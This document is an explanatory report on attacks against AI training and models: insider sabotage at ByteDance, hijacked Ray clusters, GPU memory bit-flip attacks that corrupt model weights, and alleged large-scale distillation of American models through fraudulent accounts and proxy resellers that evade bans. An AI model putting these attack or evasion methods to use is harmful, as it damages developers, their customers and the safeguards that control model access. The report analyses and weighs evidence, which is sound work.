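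In November ByteDance sued the former intern, Tian Keyu, in a Beijing court, asking for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in damages and a public apology. Tian was a postgraduate student at Peking University. According to ByteDance, he had denied the attack and blamed someone else. A few weeks later a paper on image generation, written partly at ByteDance with Tian as first author, won a best paper award at NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences.

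The $1.1 million claimed in the lawsuit gives a rough idea of the scale. If an hour on one GPU cost $2, that sum would buy 550,000 GPU-hours, or less than three days on 8,000 GPUs. This fits ByteDance's account much better than it fits the rumours. But ByteDance chose the figure and had reasons to keep it low, since a larger one would have raised questions about how an intern could do so much harm. The claim might also omit the researchers' lost time, which is hard to price.

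ByteDance's account is still valuable because companies rarely admit to sabotage by their own staff. It describes a personal grievance and does not mention a competitor or a government. It also suggests that colleagues can spend weeks looking for an ordinary bug before they suspect one another.

### Hijacked clusters

Criminals have also taken over AI clusters from outside, usually to make money from the computing power. In March 2024 the Israeli security company Oligo described a campaign it called ShadowRay that had been running for at least seven months. The attackers looked for clusters run with Ray, a widely used free program that divides AI work among many machines. Ray's developers had designed it for closed networks, so it did not require a login, but some operators had connected their clusters to the open internet.

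Oligo found hundreds of compromised clusters. The intruders installed cryptocurrency miners, which ran at the victims' expense. They could also read passwords and access keys for other services, and could have altered the models on the machines. Oligo valued the affected machines and computing power at almost $1 billion, which is the value of what the attackers could reach, not what they stole or destroyed.

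In November 2025 Oligo reported a second campaign, ShadowRay 2.0, in which attackers used hijacked clusters to search for further victims automatically. By then more than 230,000 Ray systems were reachable from the internet, up from a few thousand when the first campaign became public. The attackers limited how much of each machine they used, disguised their programs as ordinary system processes and removed miners installed by rival criminals.

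Oligo sells protection against such attacks, so it has an interest in making them sound serious, and a reachable system has not necessarily been compromised. The victims were also mostly organisations that had set up their clusters carelessly, so these cases are weak evidence about the best-protected developers. Even so, the campaigns show that strangers have had enough access to change models in real use. Mining tends to be noticed because it slows down other work and raises the electricity bill, but an intruder who changed a few numbers in a model and then left would be much harder to detect.

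### Memory errors in the laboratory

In July 2025, researchers at the University of Toronto published GPUHammer, the first attack to exploit a known weakness of ordinary computer memory on an Nvidia GPU. Memory cells sit so close together that intense activity in some can disturb their neighbours and flip a bit, turning a 0 into a 1 or the reverse. A program can therefore change data it has no permission to touch, and the researchers tested how much harm a few such changes can do.

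The team used an RTX A6000, a workstation card. They assumed that the attacker and the victim were running programs on the same GPU, as can happen when a cloud provider shares one among customers. They produced eight bit flips across the four sections of memory they tested, then used the flips against five well-known image-recognition models. In the worst case, a single flip reduced a model's accuracy from about 80% to 0.1%.

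One bit can do this because a 16-bit weight includes an exponent, which sets the size of the number. Changing the exponent's highest bit from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 2¹⁶, or 65,536. A weight of 0.01 becomes about 655, which swamps the other numbers in the calculation.

The same team found no bit flips on an A100, which uses a different type of memory, or on an RTX 3080. Error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits so that the hardware can repair single errors, blocked the attack on the A6000. Switching it on slowed AI work by up to 10% and used about 6% of the memory. Large training clusters normally have ECC on and do not share GPUs with strangers. The experiment used models that were already trained, so it did not test whether flips can spoil training.

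Three research teams went further in April 2026. GDDRHammer caused an average of 129 flips in each section of memory on a card of the same generation, about 64 times as many as GPUHammer. GeForge produced more than a thousand on an RTX 3060, a gaming card. Both used the flips to alter the tables that a GPU uses to keep one program's memory separate from another's, and then took control of the whole computer. GPUBreach, from the Toronto group, did the same even with a standard protection for the main computer switched on. An attacker with that much control could read or change a model's weights without relying on lucky flips. The teams demonstrated their attacks on workstation or gaming cards, but not on the H100s or Blackwells that large developers use.

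### Faults that look like sabotage

A model whose accuracy has collapsed to 0.1% is obviously broken, and its owner can reload a clean copy. A saboteur who wanted to waste a competitor's time would do better to cause small errors that made a model slightly worse or occasionally made training fail.

Such errors already happen without sabotage. Meta reported that while it was training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s in 2024, unexpected faults interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. It attributed most of them to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Six were cases of silent data corruption, in which a chip gives a wrong answer without reporting an error. Google wrote in 2023 that it expected silent corruption to affect the training of its Gemini models every week or two.

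These figures include only the corruption that engineers noticed. In 2025 researchers from Harvard and Amazon compared healthy machines with machines known to make silent errors. Most errors were small at each training step, but over time the models developed different weights from those trained on healthy machines. In some tests that adapted a finished model to a new task, the faulty machines also caused sudden jumps in the model's error rate. Without a healthy machine for comparison, the researchers would have had trouble telling these effects from those of bad data or poorly chosen settings.

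Engineers can look for corruption by repeating a calculation on another machine and comparing the results. Repeating every calculation would double the cost of training, so they check samples or wait until something looks wrong. Errors that follow one chip from job to job suggest a hardware defect, while errors across many healthy chips suggest a software problem, which could be accidental or deliberate. To prove sabotage, investigators usually need evidence about a person, such as a record of who changed a file, which a skilled insider may be able to delete.

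Sabotage of calculations can stay secret for many years. In April 2026 the security company SentinelOne described fast16, malicious software from about 2005 that introduced small errors into the results of engineering programs. Researchers took some twenty years to work out its purpose, and nobody has confirmed who wrote it or whether it ruined any particular project.

The public record of attacks on AI computing is therefore uneven. It probably includes nearly every missile strike on a large data centre, some of the cryptocurrency mining, and very little covert sabotage, whether by resentful employees or by states trying to slow a rival's AI project. The lack of confirmed cases does not mean that nobody has tried. But a failed training run alone is not a good reason to suspect sabotage, since large clusters break down every few hours from ordinary faults.

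## Accusations: Chinese companies and the distillation of American models

In January 2025, shortly after DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, OpenAI told the *Financial Times* it had seen signs that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. Bloomberg reported that Microsoft's security researchers had noticed people they linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API in autumn 2024. OpenAI did not publish logs or account records. Users had also noticed that V3, an earlier DeepSeek model, sometimes called itself ChatGPT. This is weak evidence, because V3 could have picked up the name from the large amount of ChatGPT-written text on the web.

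DeepSeek gave its fullest answer in September 2025, when *Nature* published the company's paper on R1. DeepSeek told the journal's reviewers that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples copied from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that the web pages used to train the underlying model included some answers from OpenAI's models.

In February 2026, three American developers complained of distillation within two weeks. OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had got round its access restrictions and were systematically collecting outputs, according to the law and policy site Just Security. OpenAI traced most such activity to China and a little to Russia, according to Caixin Global (2026), a Chinese business news service. Google reported an attack on its Gemini model that used 100,000 queries, according to Lawfare, but did not publicly name a culprit. Anthropic named three Chinese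 companies and gave figures for each.

### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has made three disclosures. The first was *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February. The second was a June letter to the Senate, in which Anthropic accused Alibaba of what it then called the largest known distillation attack on the company. The third is part of a September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which names seven Chinese companies. Anthropic counts "exchanges", each made up of a request and Claude's answer.

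| Disclosure in 2026 | Company | Exchanges | Fraudulent accounts | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | MiniMax | Over 13 million | Part of about 24,000 | Not given |
| February | Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Hundreds, part of the 24,000 | Not given |
| February | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Part of the 24,000 | Not given |
| June | Alibaba | 28.8 million | About 25,000 | Up to June |
| September | Alibaba | Over 151 million | Nearly 5,000 in one of two groups | May to July |
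| September | Moonshot | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day operation | May to July |
| September | DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | Not given | 14 days in July |
| September | Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day operation | 17 days in June and July |
| September | Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | 20 days in March and April |

The September report also accuses SenseTime and MiniMax but gives no totals for them.

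The totals are hard to compare because they cover such different periods. Moonshot's September total is almost twice DeepSeek's, but DeepSeek averaged about 860,000 exchanges a day and Moonshot about 250,000. At its July rate, DeepSeek would have reached its February total in about four hours. The June and September figures for Alibaba may overlap, so adding them could count some exchanges twice. Some of the growth since February may come from Anthropic getting better at recognising such traffic.

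The number of exchanges does not measure how much a competitor's model improved. A one-word answer and a long solution to a programming problem each count as one exchange, and a coding program may send dozens of requests to finish a single task. Anthropic says Zhipu made more than 3 million exchanges in ten days, mostly to clean up reasoning traces it had already extracted rather than to collect new material.

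### How proxy resellers work

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. Customers there often use proxy resellers, known as "transfer stations". A reseller opens thousands of accounts with false identities and fake or stolen payment cards, or uses API keys stolen from legitimate customers. It forwards each customer's request from one of these accounts and passes the answer back, so Anthropic sees the reseller's account but not the customer. If Anthropic bans the account, the reseller switches to another. Anthropic says one network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with unrelated ones.

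Resellers charge a fraction of the official price, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Some of the discount comes from stolen cards and keys. Companies can also save money by buying monthly subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among many developers, who use each one far more heavily than a normal subscriber would.

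Some resellers also save and sell their customers' conversations. Anthropic says SenseTime trained on transcripts bought this way. A company can therefore distil Claude without opening an account or sending Anthropic any requests, and the exchange counts may not include such distillation.

Anthropic also alleges that MiniMax secretly owns a reseller through a shell company. The reseller offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's or any other Chinese company's. Anthropic takes this as evidence that MiniMax set up the service to collect training data. But any reseller might focus on models that its customers cannot buy directly, so the hidden ownership is more suspicious than the choice of products.

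Ordinary Chinese programmers also use resellers, so traffic from a reseller does not prove distillation. Several AI companies can also share the same accounts. Anthropic says that after it banned one group of accounts used by Alibaba, Alibaba moved to a second group, and that some of those accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

### Customers who received Claude's answers

Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude. When a customer asked Moonshot's Kimi model a question, Moonshot would allegedly forward it to Claude through a fraudulent account and present Claude's answer as Kimi's. Moonshot allegedly did this with almost 300,000 requests in ten days and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. DeepSeek allegedly selected requests from people using its models in certain coding tools, including Anthropic's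 own Claude Code.

Xiaomi allegedly used a different method, saving customers' conversations with its own MiMo models and later replaying them through Claude to produce training data. Anthropic suspects Xiaomi offered a free trial of one model partly to collect such conversations, because most of the replays began as the trial was ending. The timing is only suggestive, since companies often run free trials to attract customers.

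Real customer requests are useful to a company that distils another's model because they are more varied than questions the company could invent and look more like normal use. But forwarding them exposes customers' information. According to Anthropic, the requests Moonshot forwarded included login details for a Russian government database, plans for a Chinese company's main AI programme and surveillance footage of one person in Chengdu. Anthropic says it does not know whether Moonshot told its customers.

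If the accusation is true, the customers and Anthropic are both victims, and the customers may be able to help confirm it. A business that kept the answers it received during that period could compare them with the usual output of both models. The comparison would not be conclusive, because a Kimi model trained on Claude's answers might sound like Claude even when Kimi had written the answer itself.

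### How Anthropic links accounts to companies

Anthropic first looks for accounts that behave alike. It says the DeepSeek accounts shared payment methods, made requests in identical patterns and coordinated their timing. The requests in these campaigns also focused on a few valuable skills and repeated the same structure tens of thousands of times.

Anthropic links groups of accounts to a company by comparing internet addresses and request metadata (the technical details sent with each request). It says it used metadata to trace accounts to particular researchers at DeepSeek and to match others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. For MiniMax, it also relied on the timing of the activity, which fitted the company's published product plans. MiniMax allegedly moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. In some cases, other companies had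 seen the same users on their own systems.

Metadata that identifies an employee is much stronger evidence than timing, because developers everywhere try new models on the day they come out. But it doesn't show why the employee was using Claude. An engineer in Beijing who uses Claude to fix an ordinary program breaks Anthropic's access rules without distilling anything.

Some companies may have revealed their purpose to Anthropic by asking Claude to help with the distillation itself. SenseTime allegedly used Claude to write its distillation software and to start and monitor training runs. Anthropic says it has "high confidence" in its attributions, but outsiders cannot verify them because it has not released the underlying account records.

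### Sharing information between American companies

A single developer often sees only part of a campaign. Anthropic says Zhipu used another American company's best model to solve computer-security challenges and used Claude mainly to grade that model's answers. Investigators could reconstruct the whole operation only by combining both companies' records.

In February Anthropic said it was sharing technical warning signs with other AI developers, cloud providers and the authorities. Bloomberg reported in April that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were exchanging information about distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. US security agencies have since called for a broader arrangement that would include cloud companies and services that sell access to many models. SecureWorld notes that the agencies did not specify who would run it or what legal protection participants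 would have.

Sharing can also spread mistakes. If one company wrongly links a group of accounts to Moonshot and the others adopt the label, their agreement may look like independent confirmation of the accusation.

### OpenAI and Moonshot

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused the company of using an internal platform to distil American models, including Anthropic's Fable, according to Quartz (2026). He also alleged that Moonshot had acquired restricted Nvidia servers in Thailand. The same day Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from OpenAI's, as Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports.

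OpenAI made its own accusation against Moonshot on 30 September, as Ruberry (2026) reports in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*. It said it had disrupted a campaign, dating back to July, to extract hidden reasoning. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* reports that OpenAI found related activity by more than 15,000 users but linked only a core group to people connected with Moonshot. If the campaign began in July, it started too late to contribute much to K3, though it could have helped with later models.

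In October The Information reported, citing unnamed sources, that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to train their newest models. The sources said the two companies turned to OpenAI after Anthropic made Claude's reasoning harder to extract. Neither OpenAI, DeepSeek nor Moonshot had publicly confirmed the report at the time.

### Testing the government's advisory

On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. They accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of taking billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. They claim that distillation is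 "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' development.

The agencies infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. But a company can collect a huge number of answers and still make most of its progress through its own research, computing power and other data. Measuring distillation's contribution would require comparing models trained with and without the American answers, or at least a breakdown of the training data. The agencies' entries for DeepSeek and Moonshot list the models the companies allegedly copied and the skills they wanted, but include neither kind of evidence. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that neither the advisory nor Anthropic's figures establish how important distillation is to China's AI industry as a whole.

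The agencies also claim that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns. SecureWorld notes that this is an inference, and that the agencies gave no direct evidence that the state directed or coordinated the campaigns.

Some of the advisory repeats Anthropic's earlier claims, including that MiniMax switched to a new Claude model within 24 hours, so those parts are not independent confirmation. The agencies must also have had other sources, because they describe the copying of Gemini and Grok and accuse StepFun, which Anthropic's disclosures do not mention. Conversely, they leave out Xiaomi and SenseTime.

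### Teachers that came too late

The agencies list 12 models that DeepSeek allegedly used "to train their R1 and V3 models" between late 2024 and mid-2025. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, and most of the models on the list did not exist then.

| Alleged teacher | Released | Earliest DeepSeek version it could have helped train |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, GPT-4o | March 2023, May 2024 | V3 and R1 |
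| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | V3 update of March 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 previews | Spring 2025 | R1 update of May 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 | May to August 2025 | V3.1, August 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | V3.2, December 2025 |

The agencies probably meant the whole R1 and V3 families, since DeepSeek kept updating both during 2025. That reading makes the list possible, but the dates are still wrong because three of the teacher models came out after mid-2025. The list also omits o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which in late 2024 was the most obvious model to copy for a company developing R1.

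This weakens the agencies' criticism of DeepSeek's best-known cost figure, the $5.6 million it gave for training V3. The agencies call the figure misleading because it leaves out the cost of data obtained by distillation, but only the few oldest models on the list could have supplied data for the original V3. DeepSeek had also said in its technical report that the figure covered only the official training run and excluded earlier research and experiments.

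The list for Moonshot has different errors. It names one model twice, as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image and as Nano Banana. It also includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published, so Moonshot could train on its answers without a fraudulent account. These mistakes suggest that officials compiled the lists from records of model names without checking them closely, but they do not make the main accusation false.

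### Did Moonshot copy Fable?

The agencies write that Moonshot extracted "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic's September report, however, says Moonshot sent the vast majority of its customers' requests in one ten-day operation to Opus, an older line of Claude models. The report's introduction says only one distillation case involved Fable or the related Mythos models, and the case in which the report discusses Fable is Zhipu's. According to Anthropic, Zhipu tried to copy Fable's computer-security skills and gave up because of the model's safeguards.

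Both accounts could be true. Anthropic did not say which models Moonshot used for the rest of its 23 million exchanges. Moonshot could also have bought Fable transcripts from a reseller, and intelligence agencies may know things about Moonshot's internal systems that Anthropic does not. But if Moonshot had copied Anthropic's best public model, Anthropic would have had good reason to say so, and the omission is a reason for caution.

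Moonshot also had only about five weeks between Anthropic's introduction of Fable 5 in June 2026 and its own release of K3. That is too little time to train a large model from scratch on Fable's answers, although Moonshot could have used them in the last stages of training. In July, British and American government testers found that K3's computer-security skills were significantly below those of other leading models, according to Axios. This does not settle whether Moonshot used Fable, because Fable's safeguards make those skills hard to copy.

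### What Chinese researchers have published

The best evidence from outside the American companies and government comes from Reuters, which reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents. Its report, carried by The Straits Times as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, describes how the use of American models' answers has spread from universities into Chinese industry. Some companies have developed software to automate the process, and specialist workers prepare the material for training.

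Mediafax's *China își antrenează modelele AI cu răspunsurile ChatGPT* summarises several cases. In 2024 researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, used another OpenAI model to translate and process them, and trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on the resulting 10,750 examples. Alibaba researchers wrote in April 2025 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in several languages. In February 2026 university researchers and employees of Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, described using GPT-4o to help train smaller models that coordinate AI programs on coding tasks.

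These researchers reported their own work, so attribution is not in doubt. Their openness also suggests that they considered it normal research. But their papers are much weaker evidence for the accusations of fraud, because researchers who mention GPT-4o's answers seldom explain what kind of account the answers came from. A published experiment also does not show that the same data went into a commercial model.

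### Denials and defences

Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation, according to IBTimes UK. The Chinese embassy in Washington called the White House's April memo on distillation "pure slander", as PC Gamer reports. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) reports that Alibaba had not responded to the June accusation when the state-run *Global Times* asked for comment.

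China's Ministry of Commerce gave Beijing's most detailed public reply on 27 July, in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026). The ministry said the accusations had no evidence or legal basis. It argued that Chinese models had appeared so soon after their American counterparts, and performed so well, that distillation could not explain them. It also called distillation a widely used technique and claimed that many American companies had distilled Chinese models.

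The timing is some evidence against the claim that Moonshot built K3 on Fable. It is weaker evidence against distillation in general, because a company can collect answers from several older models for months and add answers from a new model just before release.

The ministry did not name any American company that had distilled a Chinese model. Even if some have, the cases may differ significantly, because DeepSeek released R1 under a licence that expressly allows distillation, whereas OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid distilling their models to build competing ones.

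Chinese officials were more flexible in private, according to Reuters. When American officials raised the subject in Chengdu in July, the Chinese side defended distillation as standard practice but said it was open to acting against conduct that amounted to intellectual-property theft. It made no firm commitments.

The American government also accepts that distillation is ordinary practice. Kratsios said in July that it plays a vital role in making smaller, more efficient models, but he objected to large-scale, covert copying. The two governments therefore disagree less about the technique than about whether Chinese companies used fraud to get the American models' answers. Anthropic's unpublished account records could help to settle that question.

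### The charge of hypocrisy

Critics also accuse American developers of a double standard, because these companies trained their own models on other people's work without permission. The *New York Times* and many authors have sued OpenAI over this, and OpenAI answers that such training is fair use. Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle authors' claims that it had downloaded pirated copies of their books.

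The comparison is close, which may be awkward for the American companies. The judge who accepted Anthropic's fair-use defence also ruled that it did not excuse building a library from pirated copies. On that reasoning, using fake accounts and stolen cards would be wrong even if training on Claude's answers were not.

Critics can use the comparison to question whether OpenAI and Anthropic deserve sympathy or special government protection. It does not affect whether the accusations are accurate, or excuse Moonshot and DeepSeek if they exposed their own customers' data.

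Tian Feng, who used to head a research institute at SenseTime, described the June accusation in the *Global Times* as an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and keep Chinese companies from catching up. Three months later, Anthropic also accused SenseTime.

### What the accusers and their critics want

The accusers have money at stake. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) describes Kimi K3 as close to the best American models and 40% cheaper, which makes it harder for American developers to charge high prices and justify their valuations. OpenAI and Anthropic stand to benefit if customers come to believe K3 is stolen or if the government restricts its use. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has threatened sanctions and Entity List designations over distillation.

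Anthropic also uses its findings to argue for export controls on chips. Its February post said that Chinese companies' rapid progress depended in significant part on capabilities taken from American models, so that progress did not show the controls were failing, and that distillation on this scale requires advanced chips. Reuters suggests that distillation could instead undercut the controls by letting Chinese developers achieve more with the chips they have. The two effects can coexist, and their balance depends on how much computing power a developer saves by copying.

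The companies opposing broad restrictions have interests too. On 24 July, Nvidia's Jensen Huang published a letter co-signed by Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face, according to Caixin Global. The signatories called distillation an essential technique and asked policymakers to address unlawful extraction through targeted legal and commercial measures instead. Nvidia sells chips to companies that train and run open models, and in August Meta released an open model that it had trained partly by distillation.

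Anthropic and OpenAI have so far taken their complaints mainly to Congress and the White House. A Chinese specialist in intellectual property told Caixin Global that the two companies preferred lobbying to lawsuits because neither American nor Chinese law clearly defines distillation. A lawsuit would also let the accused companies demand the underlying records and question the investigators who interpreted them.

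## Experiments on distillation: what a copied model learns

Anthropic and OpenAI can count the requests they attribute to Chinese companies but cannot measure how much the answers improved those companies' models. Researchers can measure the effect of distillation in experiments. Their results vary widely, mainly because some student models are trained on final answers alone and others on worked reasoning, and because the student models differ greatly in capability before distillation.

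### Soft targets and temperature

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, then at Google, named distillation in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). They wanted to replace large, slow models with small ones that made nearly the same predictions.

A model that sorts images into categories first works out a score for each category, then converts the scores into probabilities. If the scores are z₁, z₂ and so on, the probability of category i is

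qᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature, normally 1. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more equal. Suppose a teacher gives a photograph of a dog these three scores:

| Category | Score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 4 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| Wolf | 2 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| Car | 0 | 0.02 | 0.09 |

An ordinary training label contains only the word "dog", while the teacher's probabilities, known as soft targets, also indicate that this dog looks more like a wolf than a car. At a temperature of T = 1, the smaller probabilities are often too close to zero to affect training, so Hinton and his colleagues raised it for both teacher and student.

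Training then reduces a loss, a number that measures the student's error. It has two parts:

L = w × T² × H(p, q) + (1 − w) × H(label, q₁)

H is the cross-entropy, −Σ pᵢ log qᵢ, which is smallest when the student's probabilities q match the teacher's probabilities p. In the first part, training changes each of the student's scores in proportion to (qᵢ − pᵢ) / T. If the student gives "dog" a probability of 0.50 at T = 2, the result is (0.50 − 0.67) / 2, or about −0.08, and training raises the score because the result is negative. These corrections shrink roughly in proportion to 1/T², and the factor T² compensates. The second part compares the student's probabilities at temperature 1, written q₁, with the correct label, and worked best with a much lower weight than the first.

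Hinton and colleagues tested distillation on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images, and a smaller one that learned only from labels made 146. When the smaller network also learned from the large one's soft targets at a temperature of 20, it made 74. They then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training images. After they corrected its bias against answering "3", it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test, because the soft targets for other digits contained information about what a 3 looks like.

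### When an outsider gets only text

A language model makes the same calculation for every token it writes, with a score for each token in its vocabulary. A developer distilling its own model has all these probabilities. An API customer usually gets only the tokens the model chose, so, as Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* points out, the original method is impossible. The customer instead trains the student to predict the teacher's text:

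L = −Σₜ log q(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the request and yₜ is the t-th token of the teacher's answer. In the dog example, the customer would receive the single word "dog". If they asked 1,000 times, they would get "dog" about 867 times, "wolf" 117 times and "car" 16 times. They could estimate the probabilities from these counts, but it would take 1,000 requests to do so for one prediction.

A student model can learn most of a teacher's specialised ability from its text, without access to its probabilities. *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of access to a Qwen3 model specially trained in mathematics. Students recovered 12% of the teacher's extra ability from only the few highest scores at each position, 56% from all the scores, and 96% from the teacher's written solutions. Those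 solutions contained the steps needed to solve the problems, whereas the score-based students had learned only from the teacher's predictions on the prompts.

### Answers, reasoning and grades

A company can use a teacher's text in three main ways. It can train its student on the teacher's final answers, on those answers with the reasoning traces that led to them, or on the student's own attempts after the teacher has graded them.

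Grading is used in reinforcement learning, in which the student model attempts a problem many times and training makes the successful attempts more likely. A program can check a sum or run code, but judging an essay or a research plan usually takes a person or another model. According to Anthropic's February disclosure, some of DeepSeek's requests asked Claude to grade answers against a list of criteria. Interconnects expresses doubt that DeepSeek was using Claude in a live training run, because the requests came through so many scattered accounts.

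A student model can learn much more from feedback on its own attempts than from copying a larger model's text. In Alibaba's 2025 technical report on its Qwen3 models, a small model scored 55.0% on AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, after copying a larger model's text. It scored 74.4% when the larger model's probabilities were used to correct its own attempts token by token, which took about a tenth of the computing time of reinforcement learning. Alibaba had those probabilities because it owned the larger model. A company using Claude through a reseller could instead ask Claude for a grade or a comment on each attempt, which contains far less information.

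### From copied style to copied reasoning

Early attempts to copy a commercial model from its text gave disappointing results. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande and colleagues (2023) trained open models with 1.5 to 13 billion weights on ChatGPT's answers. The imitation models impressed human raters because they had picked up ChatGPT's confident style and followed instructions better. But they had hardly closed the gap with ChatGPT on tests of factual knowledge, programming and problem-solving. The researchers concluded that a company with a strong underlying model had a lasting advantage, but that two companies with equally strong underlying models could easily imitate each other's behaviour.

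By 2025 open models were much stronger, and some teacher models displayed their reasoning. In January that year a team led by Stanford researchers published s1. They collected 1,000 difficult questions with reasoning traces from a Google Gemini model and used them to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, which has 32 billion weights. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s and raised the student's AIME score from 27% to 50%. Using all 59,000 examples the team had gathered raised it only to 53%, a difference of one question on a 30-question test. *Why Can Distillation Work with Limited Resources?* reported a similar effect, with fewer than 920 examples noticeably improving a model's reasoning.

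A thousand examples cannot contain much mathematics. The student had probably learned most of what it needed in its original training, and the traces taught it to work at length, check its steps and try another approach. That would also explain the 2023 results, because the weaker students had less existing ability for the examples to bring out.

DeepSeek did the same on a larger scale with its own R1 model, using about 800,000 examples to train several smaller open models. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares their scores on AIME, on an easier mathematics test called MATH and on GPQA, a set of postgraduate science questions.

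| Model | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student with 32 billion weights | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student with 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student with 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student with 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student's apparent ability depends greatly on the test. This student kept 86% of the teacher's score on MATH but only 36% on AIME, and its GPQA score is not far above the 25% expected from random guessing on four-choice questions. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes distillation as transferring ability to smaller models "with minimal performance loss". That description fits the largest student fairly well but the smallest one badly.

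### What hidden reasoning is worth

Most commercial developers now hide their models' full reasoning and return a summary, partly to make distillation harder. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026), in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, measured what a student model loses when the full reasoning is hidden. They used R1 as the teacher because its reasoning is public. The students were a Qwen model with 7 billion weights and a Llama model with 8 billion, and each was given 10,000 examples. JEEBench is a set of questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam.

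| Training material | Qwen, MATH500 | Llama, MATH500 | Qwen, JEEBench | Llama, JEEBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2% | 42.1% | 28.3% | 16.6% |
| Answers only | 61.0% | 44.0% | 21.6% | 17.2% |
| Answers and summaries | 63.0% | 45.8% | 24.0% | 18.2% |
| Answers and reconstructed reasoning | 71.8% | 50.2% | 36.3% | 24.2% |
| Answers and full reasoning | 72.2% | 59.6% | 43.7% | 23.8% |

Training on answers alone made the Qwen model worse on both tests. Training on R1's full reasoning greatly improved its JEEBench score but barely changed its MATH500 score, perhaps because Alibaba had already optimised the model for that kind of test. Another model reconstructed the reasoning using only R1's answers and summaries, and this version was often nearly as useful as the original. On a programming test, however, the Llama model's score fell from 13.1% to 9.8% even with R1's full reasoning.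 The mostly mathematical examples were therefore a poor way to teach programming, one of the main skills that Chinese companies allegedly wanted from Claude.

Zhang and colleagues also tried a closed teacher, GPT-5.4 mini, with reconstructed reasoning. The Qwen model scored 71.2% on MATH500 without any training, 67.0% after training on 5,000 requests, 77.6% after 10,000 and 80.8% after 15,000. On JEEBench, copying GPT-5.4 mini with the best version of the method gave the same 43.7% as training on R1's freely available reasoning. A company therefore gains little from secretly copying a closed model if an open one is about as good at the task.

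*The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Haghifam and colleagues, 2026) also reports that reasoning traces helped much more on easy problems than on hard ones. Before any extra training, a Llama model with 3 billion weights scored 0.8% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. It scored 3.4% after training on questions and answers alone, and 52% to 55% after training on reasoning from GPT, Claude or Gemini models. On the harder MATH problems, training on answers alone raised its score from 1% to 11%, and training on the commercial models' reasoning raised it only to 12% to 16%.

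The raw model's near-zero score on GSM8K probably means that it was not setting out its answers in the expected form. Meta's own finished version of the same small model scores about 78%. Some of the large gain therefore came from learning how to answer, which the student could have learned from a much weaker teacher.

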